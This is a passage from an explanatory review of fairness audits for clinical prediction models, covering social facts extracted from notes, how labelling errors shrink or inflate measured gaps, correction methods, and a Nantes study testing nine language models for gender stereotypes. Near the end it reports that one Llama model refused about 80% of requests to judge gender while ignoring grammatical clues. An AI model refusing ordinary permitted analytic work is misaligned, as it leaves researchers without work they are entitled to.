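The choice of measure can also change who counts as poor. In one of Liu and colleagues' two groups of patients, 652 people fell in the lowest quarter of the HOUSES index. Only 12% of them lived in a deprived area according to the national version of the Area Deprivation Index, a common neighbourhood measure, and 40% did according to the state version. When the researchers added artificial patients to balance the training data by one measure, the gap on that measure narrowed, but the gap on another sometimes widened. For example, balancing by the HOUSES index widened one model's gap on the national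 Area Deprivation Index from 8% to 25%.

### Social facts as inputs to a model

Researchers who extract social facts from notes have mostly used them as predictors in the model. *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will be hospitalized within a year. Its individual social factors, such as housing stability, came from notes. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, 28.1% were hospitalized, about 13 times the share among the 10% with the lowest scores.

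In *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, the team (Gou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the score to 17,857 primary care patients. This version relies mainly on patients' own answers. Software added information from notes only for employment, which was still recorded as "other" for 95% of patients. Without retraining, the old model did worse than chance on the new patients (AUROC 0.398). Retraining raised the AUROC to 0.671.

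Gou and colleagues checked fairness by comparing false negative rates across age, sex and race, accepting any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The most accurate version of their model passed every comparison, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.004, but only because it missed about 99% of hospitalised patients in every group. A version trained on a more balanced sample missed far fewer patients, but its error rates differed visibly between groups. It missed 48% of younger hospitalised patients and 23% of those aged 65 or over. It also missed 54% of Hispanic patients and 39% of non-Hispanic white patients who were hospitalised. An audit should therefore report each group's error rate as well as the ratio between them.

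The team could also have compared patients by housing, since the data list 1,947 people as homeless and 9,363 as stably housed. The 30% of patients held back for testing would include about 580 of the homeless patients. At the overall hospitalisation rate of 4.2%, about 25 of these would have been hospitalised, enough to measure a false negative rate of 30% to within 18 percentage points. However, some of the social data look doubtful. The records list 93% of patients as having a financial constraint and 99.9% as paying for themselves, which is implausible for an ordinary group of clinics.

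Yeh and colleagues likewise used software to extract nine kinds of social information from the notes of 6,207 heart failure patients, but they didn't report how accurate the extraction was. Financial constraint was among the three most important predictors for both types of heart failure they studied. However, they compared error rates only by sex, race and age, so the results don't show whether the models missed patients with financial constraints more often.

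### The case for social groups

*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* observes that many clinical algorithms ignore income, employment and housing, and that developers often don't test them across varied populations. An audit by race or sex can show that a model does worse for some patients but gives little idea why. A gap in performance between patients with and without secure housing suggests possible causes to check, such as missed appointments, lost letters or thin records.

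Yang and colleagues also argue that social circumstances are easier to act on, because a hospital or insurer can change some of them. They give the example of patients who miss appointments because they lack transport. Some American insurers and health organisations now work with ride-share companies to take patients to their visits. A hospital that found that its model worked poorly for patients without transport could offer rides, or stop treating a missed appointment as a sign of low need.

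A gap in error rates between social groups doesn't prove that the social problem caused the errors, since the groups may also differ in age or illness. If the groups are large enough, the auditor can compare patients of similar age and illness, as SLOGAN's severity term is meant to allow.

### Objections

Social labels are also less reliable than a recorded age or sex. *Homeless Services Data vs Health Records to Recognize Homelessness* matched clients of a homeless services database to their hospital records. The hospital had potentially missed their homelessness in 64% of 967 emergency visits and 39% of 332 admissions. In the emergency department, the patients it missed were about five years younger on average than those it recognised, and 11% were adults with families, compared with 3% of those recognised. An audit that relied on the hospital's records would therefore underrepresent younger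 homeless people and adults with families.

Attention to housing or income could also displace attention to race. Suppose a model's false positive rate is 30% for patients in unstable housing and 10% for those in stable housing, whatever their race. If 40% of Black patients and 10% of white patients have unstable housing, the overall rates are 18% and 12%. An auditor who compared patients only within each housing group would report no racial gap, even though the overall false positive rate is 50% higher for Black patients than for white patients.

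Yang and colleagues discuss a similar result for prostate cancer, from a review of 47 studies. Black patients had higher death rates than white patients in studies that took little account of social circumstances, and lower rates in studies that took more. Yang and colleagues warn against concluding that racial disparities don't exist. Discrimination can affect who has secure housing, so adjusting for housing can remove part of the effect that an auditor wants to measure. Auditors can avoid this problem by reporting the overall racial gap alongside the gap within each housing group.

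The evidence is also mixed. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* tested models that predict childhood obesity and found that they performed slightly better for African American patients and for those on Medicaid than for the whole population. Insurance, like county income or house size, is only a proxy for the patient's circumstances. None of these studies reports a predictive model's error rates for groups defined by housing or employment recorded in patients' notes.

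## How extraction errors distort an audit

The size and direction of the distortion in an audit depend on which patients the extractor mislabels. A bigger sample doesn't reduce the distortion, because the extractor will mislabel about the same share of patients.

### Errors that shrink a gap

In a hypothetical audit of a readmission model, none of the 10,000 patients returned to hospital within a month, so every flag is a false positive. The model flags 30% of the 500 patients who are homeless and 20% of the 9,500 who have a home, so the true gap in false positive rates is 10 percentage points.

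The auditor doesn't know which patients are homeless and relies on an extractor. Its sensitivity (recall) is 80%, so it finds 400 of the 500 homeless patients. Its specificity, the share of housed patients it correctly labels as housed, is 97%, so it wrongly labels 285 of the 9,500 housed patients as homeless. If these labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the model flags 30% of the homeless patients the extractor missed and 20% of the housed patients the extractor mislabelled.

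| | Labelled homeless | Labelled housed |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless patients | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 120 | 30 |
| Housed patients | 285 | 9,215 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 57 | 1,843 |
| Observed false positive rate | 177 of 685 (25.8%) | 1,873 of 9,315 (20.1%) |

The audit shows a gap of 5.7 points instead of the true gap of 10. The 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points, giving a range of 2.4 to 9.1, which excludes the true gap.

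The size of the distortion depends on how many labels are right. The positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision, here 400 of 685, or 58.4%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "housed" labels that are right, here 9,215 of 9,315, or 98.9%. Both count only patients without the outcome. Each labelled group is a mixture of homeless and housed patients, so its false positive rate is a weighted average of the two true rates:

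observed rate, labelled homeless = PPV × FPR(homeless) + (1 − PPV) × FPR(housed)

observed rate, labelled housed = (1 − NPV) × FPR(homeless) + NPV × FPR(housed)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap

In the example, the factor is 0.584 + 0.989 − 1, or 0.573, which turns 10 points into 5.7. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, derived an equivalent formula for gaps in true positive rates. It requires the label to be independent of the model's prediction among patients with the same outcome and the same true group. If that holds and the extractor does better than chance, the factor lies between 0 and 1, so the errors can make a gap look smaller but not larger.

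The same extractor distorts an audit more when the group is rarer:

| Homeless patients among the 10,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed gap (true gap 10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80% | 97% | 8.2 |
| 500 | 80% | 97% | 5.7 |
| 100 | 80% | 97% | 2.1 |
| 500 | 80% | 100% | 9.9 |
| 500 | 100% | 97% | 6.4 |

The last two rows show that false labels cause nearly all the distortion. The 285 mislabelled patients make up 42% of the labelled homeless group, while the 100 missed patients make up only 1% of the much larger housed group. An auditor studying a rare group should therefore prefer a cautious extractor, such as an LLM instructed to accept only explicit evidence. This makes the audit's estimates somewhat less precise, because the labelled group is smaller, and it is safe only if the missed patients resemble those the extractor finds.

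### Errors that exaggerate or hide a gap

The patients an extractor misses often differ from those it finds in how likely the audited model is to flag them wrongly. Clinicians record more about patients who visit often, and the model may also be more likely to flag those patients. Suppose the extractor makes no false labels but misses 100 of 500 homeless patients, whose notes don't mention a housing problem. The model wrongly flags 35% of the 400 patients with a documented housing problem and 10% of the 100 without one. The audit would measure a rate of 35% for homeless patients, but the true rate is 30% (150 of 500).

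The audit now compares 35% with 19.9%, the combined rate for the 9,500 housed patients and the 100 missed patients. The resulting gap is 15.1 points, about one and a half times the true gap. The formula would have predicted 9.9 points, because it assumes that the missed patients have the same false positive rate as those the extraction found.

The error can also go the other way and hide a real disadvantage. If the model treats missed appointments as a warning sign, it may wrongly flag many patients who rarely see a doctor, and these patients also have few chances to mention their housing. If the rate is 20% for documented homeless patients and 70% for undocumented ones, the true rate for homeless patients is again 30%. But the audit compares 20.0% with 20.5% and finds no disadvantage.

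Poor documentation was associated with model errors in the asthma study summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*.

Audits outside medicine show how large the distortion can be. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, used software to guess race from surnames in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. The disparity measured with the guessed labels was 0.02, but the true disparity was above 0.10. The guessed labels also reversed the fairness ranking of two types of model, so a developer using them would have chosen the less fair one.

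An extractor's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of an audit's accuracy. Awasthi and colleagues compared seven programs that guessed people's sex in a public income dataset, where the true gap was 11.5 points. A program with 83.8% accuracy led to an estimated gap of 20.5 points, while one with 83.4% accuracy led to an estimate of about 10.

### What "no gap" means

If the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors, a true gap of zero produces an observed gap of zero, apart from chance variation. But a small observed gap doesn't guarantee a small true gap. Suppose an audit using the first extractor finds a gap of 1 point with a margin of error of 3.4. Dividing both by 0.573 to correct for the labelling errors gives 1.7 points with a margin of 5.9, so the true gap could be nearly 8 points. An auditor who considers 5 points unacceptable couldn't clear the model.

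If an extractor assigns labels at random, the audit will show no gap between groups, however unfair the model is. A finding of no gap therefore means little without the labels' PPV and NPV, and even those aren't enough if the mislabelled patients differ from the rest.

Some of the variation may also come from the audit procedure itself. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) looks at audits that recommend one of several ways to make a model fairer. It argues that a change in the recommendation is hard to interpret without knowing how often the recommendation changes when an auditor reruns the audit with no labels missing.

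### When the model reads the same notes

Many newer medical models also read clinical notes, so they may misread the same sentences as the extractor. For example, if a note mentions that a patient volunteers at a homeless shelter, the extractor might label the patient as homeless, and a readmission model that has learned to associate the word "homeless" with higher risk might flag the patient.

Return to the first extractor, with its 285 false labels, but suppose that the model's true false positive rate is 20% for homeless and housed patients alike. If it wrongly flags 40% of the 285 because of the same misleading words, the audit shows:

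- 194 of 685 patients labelled homeless wrongly flagged (28.3%)
- 1,806 of 9,315 patients labelled housed wrongly flagged (19.4%)

The audit reports a gap of 8.9 points where none exists. The model instead harms housed people whose notes contain a particular word, so a hospital that tried to fix how the model treats homeless patients would be working on the wrong problem.

The extractor and the model can also miss the same phrases. If neither recognizes "sleeping in his car" as homelessness, the extractor leaves that patient out of the homeless group and the model gives him a lower risk. This could produce the rates of 35% and 10% in the earlier example. The danger is probably greatest when the same LLM does both jobs. Group labels from a questionnaire or a shelter's records are less likely to share the model's errors, though they contain other errors.

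### How the remedies compare

The next table compares several methods on the two main examples. In the first, labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors. In the second, the extractor produces no false positives but misses patients whom the model rarely flags. The true gap is 10 points in both, and the figures exclude chance variation.

| Method | Unrelated errors | Missed patients differ |
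|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels, uncorrected | 5.7 | 15.1 |
| Dividing by PPV + NPV − 1 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| Weighting by probability | 4.4 | 12.1 |
| Hand-checked samples | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Worst-case bounds | −22 to 37 | 8 to 29 |

### Hand-checked samples

The most dependable remedy is to find out the true status of some patients. An auditor can draw a random sample from each of four sets, formed by combining the extractor's label with the model's prediction. For the first example, the sets look like this:

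| Label and prediction | Patients | Truly homeless |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled homeless, flagged | 177 | 120 (68%) |
| Labelled homeless, not flagged | 508 | 280 (55%) |
| Labelled housed, flagged | 1,873 | 30 (1.6%) |
| Labelled housed, not flagged | 7,442 | 70 (0.9%) |

The auditor uses the samples to estimate the four percentages, then multiplies each by the size of its set to get the number of homeless patients in it. From these numbers, the auditor can calculate that the model flagged 150 of 500. This works whether or not the two programs' errors are related, as long as the samples are random and the checkers are right. Awasthi and colleagues give a general formula that uses the same information.

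Rare cases make the checking time-consuming. In a sample of 200 from the last set, the auditor would expect to find only about two homeless patients, and each would stand for 37 others. Finding one more or one fewer would noticeably change the result. Checking all 177 patients in the first set and 200 in each of the others means reading 777 records. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) cites earlier work that gives ten minutes as the upper figure for a discharge summary. At ten minutes each, the 777 records would take about 130 hours.

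Awasthi and colleagues needed far fewer checks on the income data than with random sampling because they checked the people about whom their program was least certain. However, an extractor may be quite certain that a patient is housed when the note omits a recent eviction.

Rereading the notes also can't reveal homelessness that no clinician wrote down. To find those cases, the auditor has to ask patients or match their records to another source, such as a homeless services database.

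Statistical methods can make estimates from a small checked sample more precise by also using the software's labels for everyone. In prediction-powered inference, an analyst calculates a result from those labels, uses the checked sample to estimate the error in that result, and subtracts it. Gao and Gronsbell use a related method for fairness audits. In two audits, one with health records and one with medical images, it cut the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly what an auditor would gain by checking twice as many patients. But their method fills in missing outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease, and assumes the auditor already knows each patient's group.

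### Correction with known error rates

If the errors are unrelated, the auditor can divide the observed gap by PPV + NPV − 1. In the first example, this restores the 10-point gap but widens the margin of error from 3.4 to 5.9 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the PPV and NPV. The auditor has to measure both values locally, because an extractor with the same sensitivity and specificity at two hospitals will have a lower PPV at the one where fewer patients are homeless.

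Awasthi and colleagues tested the correction on 2,883 English and German footballers. One model predicted whether a player earned more than the median wage, and another program guessed his nationality from his name. The assumption was reasonable here because a player's name should reveal little about the wage model's errors once his nationality and wage are known. The true gap averaged 14 points. The uncorrected estimate was off by 8.3 points on average, and the corrected one by 4.6 when the researchers knew the true nationality of 250 players. When they knew it for only 100, the corrected estimate was off by 5.4 points, compared with 8.4 for an estimate from those 100 players alone.

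On the income data, where the assumption clearly failed, dividing by the factor gave a worse estimate than leaving the gap uncorrected. The same happens in the second example in the table, where the correction moves the estimated gap from 15.1 points to 15.3, slightly further from the truth.

Zhu and colleagues estimate the error rates without checked labels by using three guesses for each person. If the errors in the guesses are independent, they can estimate each one's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between them. A hospital could try this with an extractor, diagnosis codes and a questionnaire. Three LLMs reading the same note would be a poor choice, because they could all misread it in the same way.

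### Probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels

An extractor that is 60% sure a patient is homeless loses that doubt when it has to answer yes or no. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, suggest keeping the probability and using it as a weight. For a false positive rate, the calculation covers only patients without the outcome:

weighted FPR = sum of the probabilities of flagged patients / sum of the probabilities of all patients

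A patient with a 60% probability of being homeless counts as 0.6 of a homeless patient and 0.4 of a housed one. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses a similar formula but divides by everyone in the group, including people who had the outcome, so its results aren't comparable with an ordinary false positive rate.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of weighting with loans in two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. In the rich neighbourhood, 70 people belong to group A and 30 to group B, and in the poor one the numbers are reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds a gap of 100 points, while one who weights each person by the neighbourhood's share of each group finds the correct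 40. An audit that uses a zip code's poverty rate to label individual patients as poor can exaggerate a gap for the same reason.

Weighting fails if people with the same probability of belonging to a group are treated differently depending on their true group. In a second version of the example, group B has a slightly higher approval rate than group A within each neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but majority labels give 46 and weighting, calculated from the same figures, gives 18. On about 17 million real mortgage applications, weighting underestimated racial gaps and yes-or-no labels overestimated them.

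Chen and colleagues also show that this bias disappears if the probabilities take into account everything the audited model uses, because two patients with identical inputs get the same prediction whether or not they are homeless. An extractor that uses the same notes as the model could therefore help in theory. But its probabilities would have to be accurate for each kind of note and, for a false positive rate, among patients without the outcome. An extractor that gives the shelter volunteer a 95% probability of being homeless doesn't meet that requirement. The confidence an LLM reports may not be a reliable probability either, so the auditor would have to compare it with checked cases.

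In the first example, weighting does worse than the plain labels. Patients labelled homeless have a 58% probability of being homeless and the others about 1%, which gives a weighted gap of 4.4 points. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, pair this estimate with another, the slope of a line that shows how the error rate rises with the probability. With only two probability values, the slope equals the gap after division by PPV + NPV − 1, so here it is 10 points. The true gap lies between the two estimates if both of these conditions hold:

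- Among patients with the same probability, the model flags homeless patients more often than housed ones.
- Among patients with the same true status, the model flags those with a higher probability more often.

The bracket also works if both relationships run in the opposite direction. An estimate is exact when its relationship is absent, as is the case for the slope here. In the second example, the estimates are 12.1 and 15.3, and the true gap of 10 lies outside them. The bracket fails because, among patients labelled housed, the model flags 10% of the homeless and 20% of the others, which breaks the first condition. A checked sample can reveal this if it contains enough of the missed homeless patients. On voter registration data, Elzayn and colleagues obtained ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

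### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who assumes nothing about which patients were mislabelled can calculate the largest and smallest gaps that fit the data. In the first example, the auditor knows that 400 of the 685 patients labelled homeless really are, but not which ones. All 177 flagged patients in that group might be homeless, or none of them. Likewise, all or none of the 100 missed patients might have been flagged. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 22 points in favour of homeless patients to 37 points against them, a range too wide to show whether the model disadvantages them.

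A much better extractor that missed only 20 homeless patients and made only 10 false labels would put the gap between 7 and 13 points, enough to establish that a gap exists. Keeping false labels that low requires a specificity of 99.9%.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that when one dataset contains the model's predictions and another contains the group labels, the data generally can't determine the gap between groups, no matter how many people they cover. They calculate the narrowest range of gaps consistent with both datasets. For mortgage approvals, with location and income as clues to race, all the ranges included both the true gap and zero.

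The medical example was more informative. It used 4,891 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose varies widely between people, and a model that predicts who needs a high dose. Genetic variants strongly predict both race and dose. With these variants alone, the ranges showed that the model identified the need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others. Adding the patients' current medicines showed that the model identified this need more often in Black patients than in the rest. The comparison between white and Black patients remained unclear.

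Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, give simpler bounds that need only the labels' error rates and the observed results. They tested the bounds on chest X-rays, using software that predicted the patient's sex and was wrong for 2.3% of images. The worst possible gap in true positive rates was about 10 points, and adjusting the diagnostic model lowered it to 6. Their formula requires that, in each labelled group, wrong labels outnumber neither the flagged patients nor the unflagged ones. The first homelessness extractor fails this requirement because it has 285 wrong labels and only 177 flagged patients. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) extends worst-case bounds to measures of calibration.

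### Use with clinical notes

No published audit appears to have applied any of these corrections to social groups extracted from clinical notes. Tests of the corrections mostly used race or nationality guessed from names and addresses, or sex guessed from images and other data. Housing status is harder in some ways because it changes over time and a note may not mention it.

The closest work corrects for data errors in medical research rather than in audits. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) combines a small number of checked charts with error-prone diagnoses from health records. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) deals with patient characteristics that AI has extracted from records. Researchers often buy such data from a company that checked the data's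 accuracy but doesn't share the checked cases. They use the data in a Cox model, which estimates how each characteristic affects the risk of an event, such as death, over time.

Sondhi's method needs a table from the company showing how the extracted values relate to the true ones. For a single yes-or-no characteristic, the table contains one number, PPV + NPV − 1, and the correction is again a division. With several characteristics, the table also captures errors in one that depend on another. For example, a program may mistake retired patients for unemployed ones more often if they live alone. In simulations, the correction removed much of the bias, though Sondhi warns that it is least reliable for yes-or-no characteristics, which include most social facts.

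The method also assumes that extraction errors are unrelated to the outcome. That assumption could easily fail in a readmission study, because patients who return to hospital have more notes.

Sondhi also shows that two extractors with identical precision, recall and F1 can bias a study by different amounts, so the scores that companies usually publish aren't enough to correct for that bias. For an audit, a company would need to report PPV and NPV separately for patients with and without the outcome, and preferably for flagged and unflagged patients too.

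## A full case from Nantes: from patient notes to a test of nine language models

Researchers at Nantes University Hospital, in western France, have applied most of the steps described so far to one set of notes. Adrien Bazoge led the first study, *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, in which a team labelled social histories and trained an extractor on them. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) then used the labelled records to test whether language models guess a patient's gender from social facts.

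### From the hospital's archive to 1,700 social histories

The hospital's data warehouse covers nearly 1.5 million patients. The team started with 1,144,443 notes on adults, written between August 2018 and June 2022, and narrowed them to 206,973 consultation and hospital-stay reports. Only 32,666 of these (16%) had a social history section. A rule-based program extracted the sections, and the team drew 1,700 at random, from 1,646 patients. Because the sample excludes reports without such a section, the labels can show how common a fact is in the hospital's social histories, but not among all its patients.

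The label scheme covers 13 determinants: living situation, marital status, children, employment status, occupation, housing, income, education, country of birth, physical activity, alcohol, tobacco and drugs. Annotators choose a value for some of these, such as "alone" or "with others" for living situation, but only mark the words for others, such as occupation and income. They also link each fact to details such as the number of children or the year a patient stopped smoking.

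The team labelled the sections in three rounds, using the rulings on borderline phrases described earlier. By the second round, agreement between annotators had reached an F1 of 0.73 on the phrases themselves and 0.83 on the links between facts and details. In the third round each annotator worked alone, so most sections have only one person's labels.

The team used 70% of the sections to fine-tune Flan-T5-Large, 10% for development and 20% for testing. The model reads a section and lists the social facts with their details. Another program then looks for the listed words in the original text. If the same words occur more than once, it takes the first match it hasn't already used, which is sometimes the wrong one.

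### Strong and weak attributes

These are the extractor's scores for choosing the right value in the Nantes test sections:

| Attribute | F1 |
|---|---|
| Children | 0.99 |
| Tobacco | 0.93 |
| Living alone or with others | 0.91 |
| Marital status | 0.90 |
| Alcohol | 0.84 |
| Physical activity | 0.80 |
| Employment status | 0.75 |
| Drugs | 0.54 |
| Housing | 0.42 |

For attributes without fixed values, the team checked whether the extractor marked roughly the right words and linked them correctly. On this measure, the extractor scored 0.90 for occupation, 0.81 for country of birth, 0.61 for education and 0.18 for income.

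The housing score averages two F1 scores, one for stable and one for unstable housing, but the test sections contain 203 labels for stable housing and only three for unstable. The published precision, recall and F1 are what they would be if the extractor scored about 0.84 on stable housing and zero on unstable housing, so it apparently missed all three unstable cases. An auditor who ran it on the hospital's notes could get a fairly accurate count of patients who live alone but might miss everyone without a home.

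The extractor did about as well on two other collections that the team has made public. Its macro-F1 was 0.78 on 340 histories that a physician invented and 0.76 on 364 American histories that GPT-4o translated into French. It was much less reliable when it had to find every fact and detail in the Nantes sections, with a macro-F1 of 0.63 if overlapping phrases counted as a match and 0.48 if the words had to be identical.

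### What the errors were

An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs*, counts 698 differences between the extractor's output and the human labels:

| Kind of difference | Count |
|---|---|
| Extractor missed a fact | 224 |
| Extractor found a fact that wasn't there | 125 |
| Human annotation was wrong | 105 |
| Label was right but the marked words differed | 94 |
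| Output was in the wrong format | 63 |
| Words were right but the label was wrong | 58 |
| Program matched the wrong place in the text | 26 |
| Software couldn't handle a French character | 3 |

In 199 cases (29%), either the human annotation was wrong or the extractor chose the right label but marked different words than the annotator did. The published scores therefore understate how often the extractor's answers were usable. The three errors involving characters are easy to fix but typical of software built mainly for English. The model couldn't produce the letter "ï", so it wrote "cocane" for "cocaïne", and the search program couldn't find that word in the note.

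### On whole notes

The team also labelled 400 complete notes on patients with tuberculosis or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. The extractor had been trained only on social histories. Its macro-F1 was 0.79 on the social history sections of these notes but 0.40 on the complete notes, mainly because precision fell from 0.85 to 0.42. For employment status, precision fell from 0.84 to 0.17, so about five in six of the employment values it extracted were wrong.

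The team also measured how much information an auditor would miss by reading only the social history sections. The annotators made 665 labels in the 400 notes, 204 of them outside a social history section. Of those 204, 81 repeated information already in the note's social history section. The auditor would miss the other 123 (18.5% of all labels), including 87 from notes that had no such section.

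### The comparison with codes

According to the paper's abstract, the extractor found at least one social determinant for 95.8% of patients, compared with 2.8% for diagnosis codes. But in the paper's detailed comparison, human annotators, not the extractor, found at least one for 1,621 of the 1,646 patients (98.5%), compared with 46 (2.8%) for the codes.

The 98.5% figure doesn't mean that the notes reveal nearly every patient's social problems. The team chose only notes with a social history section, so a figure near 100% was likely from the start. Almost anything also counts toward it, including being married, having a daughter or never having smoked.

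The 2.8% also overstates how well the codes did, because the team matched them to social facts generously. It counted a code for a live birth as evidence that the patient had children. It also counted code Z29.0, "isolation", as living alone, although in the international classification that code refers to isolating a patient to prevent infection. Many of the coded facts that the notes didn't confirm came from this code and from one for loneliness. Some of the patients coded Z29.0 may have been in isolation rooms, especially as the data include the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic.

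The notes contained an average of 5.45 social facts for patients born in France and 4.87 for patients born abroad, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The team calls this a possible disparity in how complete the data are.

### From a note to a gender-neutral record

Ngo and colleagues used the human annotations of the 1,700 sections rather than the extractor's output. The extractor's failure to detect unstable housing therefore didn't affect their test, but the test also can't show what would happen if a hospital repeated it with extracted values.

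They kept the 958 records that included an occupation and at least three social facts. Of these patients, 52% were men and 48% were women. The filter may have removed more patients born abroad, because their notes held fewer facts.

A patient's gender is hard to hide in French. A retired man is "retraité" and a retired woman "retraitée", and most job titles also change with gender. The researchers therefore replaced each sentence with a set of fields. Where the scheme had fixed values, they wrote "yes" beside the value that applied. For occupations, three French annotators agreed on a form with both versions of the job title, such as "infirmier/infirmière" for a nurse.

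Here is one of their examples in English:

| Social history | Structured record |
|---|---|
| Married, lives with his wife in a house with an upper floor. | Living with others: yes; married: yes; housing: yes |
| No home help, independent. | |
| A daughter of 57, and a son of 53 in the south-east. | Descendants: yes |
| Retired, former factory director. | Retired: yes; last occupation: factory director (masculine/feminine) |
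| No alcohol misuse, according to his wife. | No alcohol use: yes |
| Apparently uses a walking frame. | |

The record no longer mentions the wife or the children's ages, which suggest a patient of about 80. It contains little beyond the facts the researchers wanted to test. Someone using the same format could also change one field, for example from "factory director" to "cleaner", without rewriting a paragraph.

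The French record still has some gendered wording. Its field names use masculine forms, including "Marié" (married) and "Veuf" (widower), and the published examples put the masculine job title first. French forms commonly use the masculine as a default, but a language model might take it as a sign that the patient is a man. Repeating the test with feminine field names and the feminine job title first would show how much this wording affects the results.

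### The question and the score

The researchers told each model that it was a French doctor and asked it to determine the patient's gender from the record on a seven-point scale. A 1 meant female, a 7 meant male and a 4 meant uncertain. Answers of 2 and 6 meant "probably" female or male, and answers of 3 and 5 meant "possibly".

Because the record was supposed to contain no gendered language, Ngo and colleagues treated any answer other than 4 as possible evidence of a stereotype. They summarised a model's answers with a version of the root-mean-square error, a standard measure of how far a set of numbers lies from a target:

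score = sign × √(sum of (answer − 4)² / number of answers)

The sign is positive if the answers lean male on average and negative if they lean female. The paper attributes the sign to the mean absolute error, but that is never negative, so the sign must come from the ordinary average. Squaring gives confident answers extra weight, so a 7 counts nine times as much as a 5.

Suppose a model answers 6, 6, 5, 4 and 2 for five patients. The distances from 4 are 2, 2, 1, 0 and −2. Their squares add up to 13. Dividing by 5 gives 2.6, whose square root is 1.61. The score is +1.61 because the average distance, +0.6, is positive.

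Other invented answers show how the score behaves:

| Answers | Average distance from 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | +0.6 | +0.77 |
| 6, 6, 5, 4, 2 | +0.6 | +1.61 |
| 7, 7, 4, 2, 1 | +0.2 | +2.49 |
| 7, 6, 4, 1, 1 | −0.2 | −2.49 |

The first two models lean towards men equally, but the second scores twice as high because its answers are more spread out. The last two models behave almost identically, but their scores have opposite signs. The size of the score mostly reflects how readily a model gives a definite answer, and the sign can depend on a handful of answers.

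Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, measure these two things separately. Their "neutrality" measure is the average distance from an even split between men and women, whichever way the model leans. Their "skew" measure keeps the sign of each distance, so opposite leanings cancel out. Reporting both would make the Nantes results easier to interpret.

### What the nine models answered

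Ngo and colleagues chose models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Six were general-purpose models, one smaller and one larger from each of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The other three, OpenBioLLM, Med42 and HuatuoGPT, were large models adapted for medicine. They ran each model three times on the full set of records, and its scores varied very little between runs.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.25, meaning it often gave confident answers and leaned male overall. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.65. The two Qwen models more often answered "uncertain". Ngo and colleagues conclude that smaller models generally rely more on stereotypes, though on 100 of the records the small Qwen model (0.97) and the large one (0.96) scored almost the same. Mistral's two models behaved quite differently from each other. The researchers suggest that the smaller one's limited vocabulary may explain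 this, but the two also differ in design and training.

The medically adapted models had slightly higher scores than the general models they were compared with, so a medical model isn't necessarily the safer choice for a hospital. But the difference may partly come from the version, since OpenBioLLM and Med42 are based on Llama 3 and the general model in the comparison is the later Llama 3.3. The two medical models also differed from each other. In a sample of 100 records, Med42 linked jobs to gender more strongly than Llama 3.3 did, while OpenBioLLM linked them less strongly.

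### With and without gendered wording

To see how much the rewriting mattered, Ngo and colleagues gave four models the same 100 patients in four formats:

| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2.51 | 2.48 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| Sentences with social facts | 2.54 | 2.48 | 2.35 | 1.89 |
| Fields in original wording | 2.60 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.85 |
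| Neutral fields | 2.25 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Reducing the text to fields while keeping the original words had little effect on the scores. They fell only when the gendered wording was removed, dropping by more than half for the smaller Qwen model. Ngo and colleagues infer that the models relied mainly on gendered grammar when it was available, and that the neutral records removed most of it.

The first three rows don't measure stereotypes, though, because a model that reads "lives with his wife" and answers 7 has most likely understood the note. In another row, the same high score can mean that the model guessed without evidence.

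The researchers also told models to predict gender while ignoring grammatical clues. The Llama model refused about 80% of the time, and answered "uncertain" in 15% of cases and "male" in 5%. The Qwen model always answered "uncertain". Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that a well-chosen instruction could reduce the effect of stereotypes in practice.

### Links with occupation

The researchers calculated odds ratios to see which facts led a model to its guess, which the score can't show. Suppose a model guesses "male" for 75 of 100 manual workers and for 50 of 100 other patients. The odds of a male guess are 75 to 25, or 3, for the manual workers and 50 to 50, or 1, for the others, so the odds ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean no link between manual work and a male guess.

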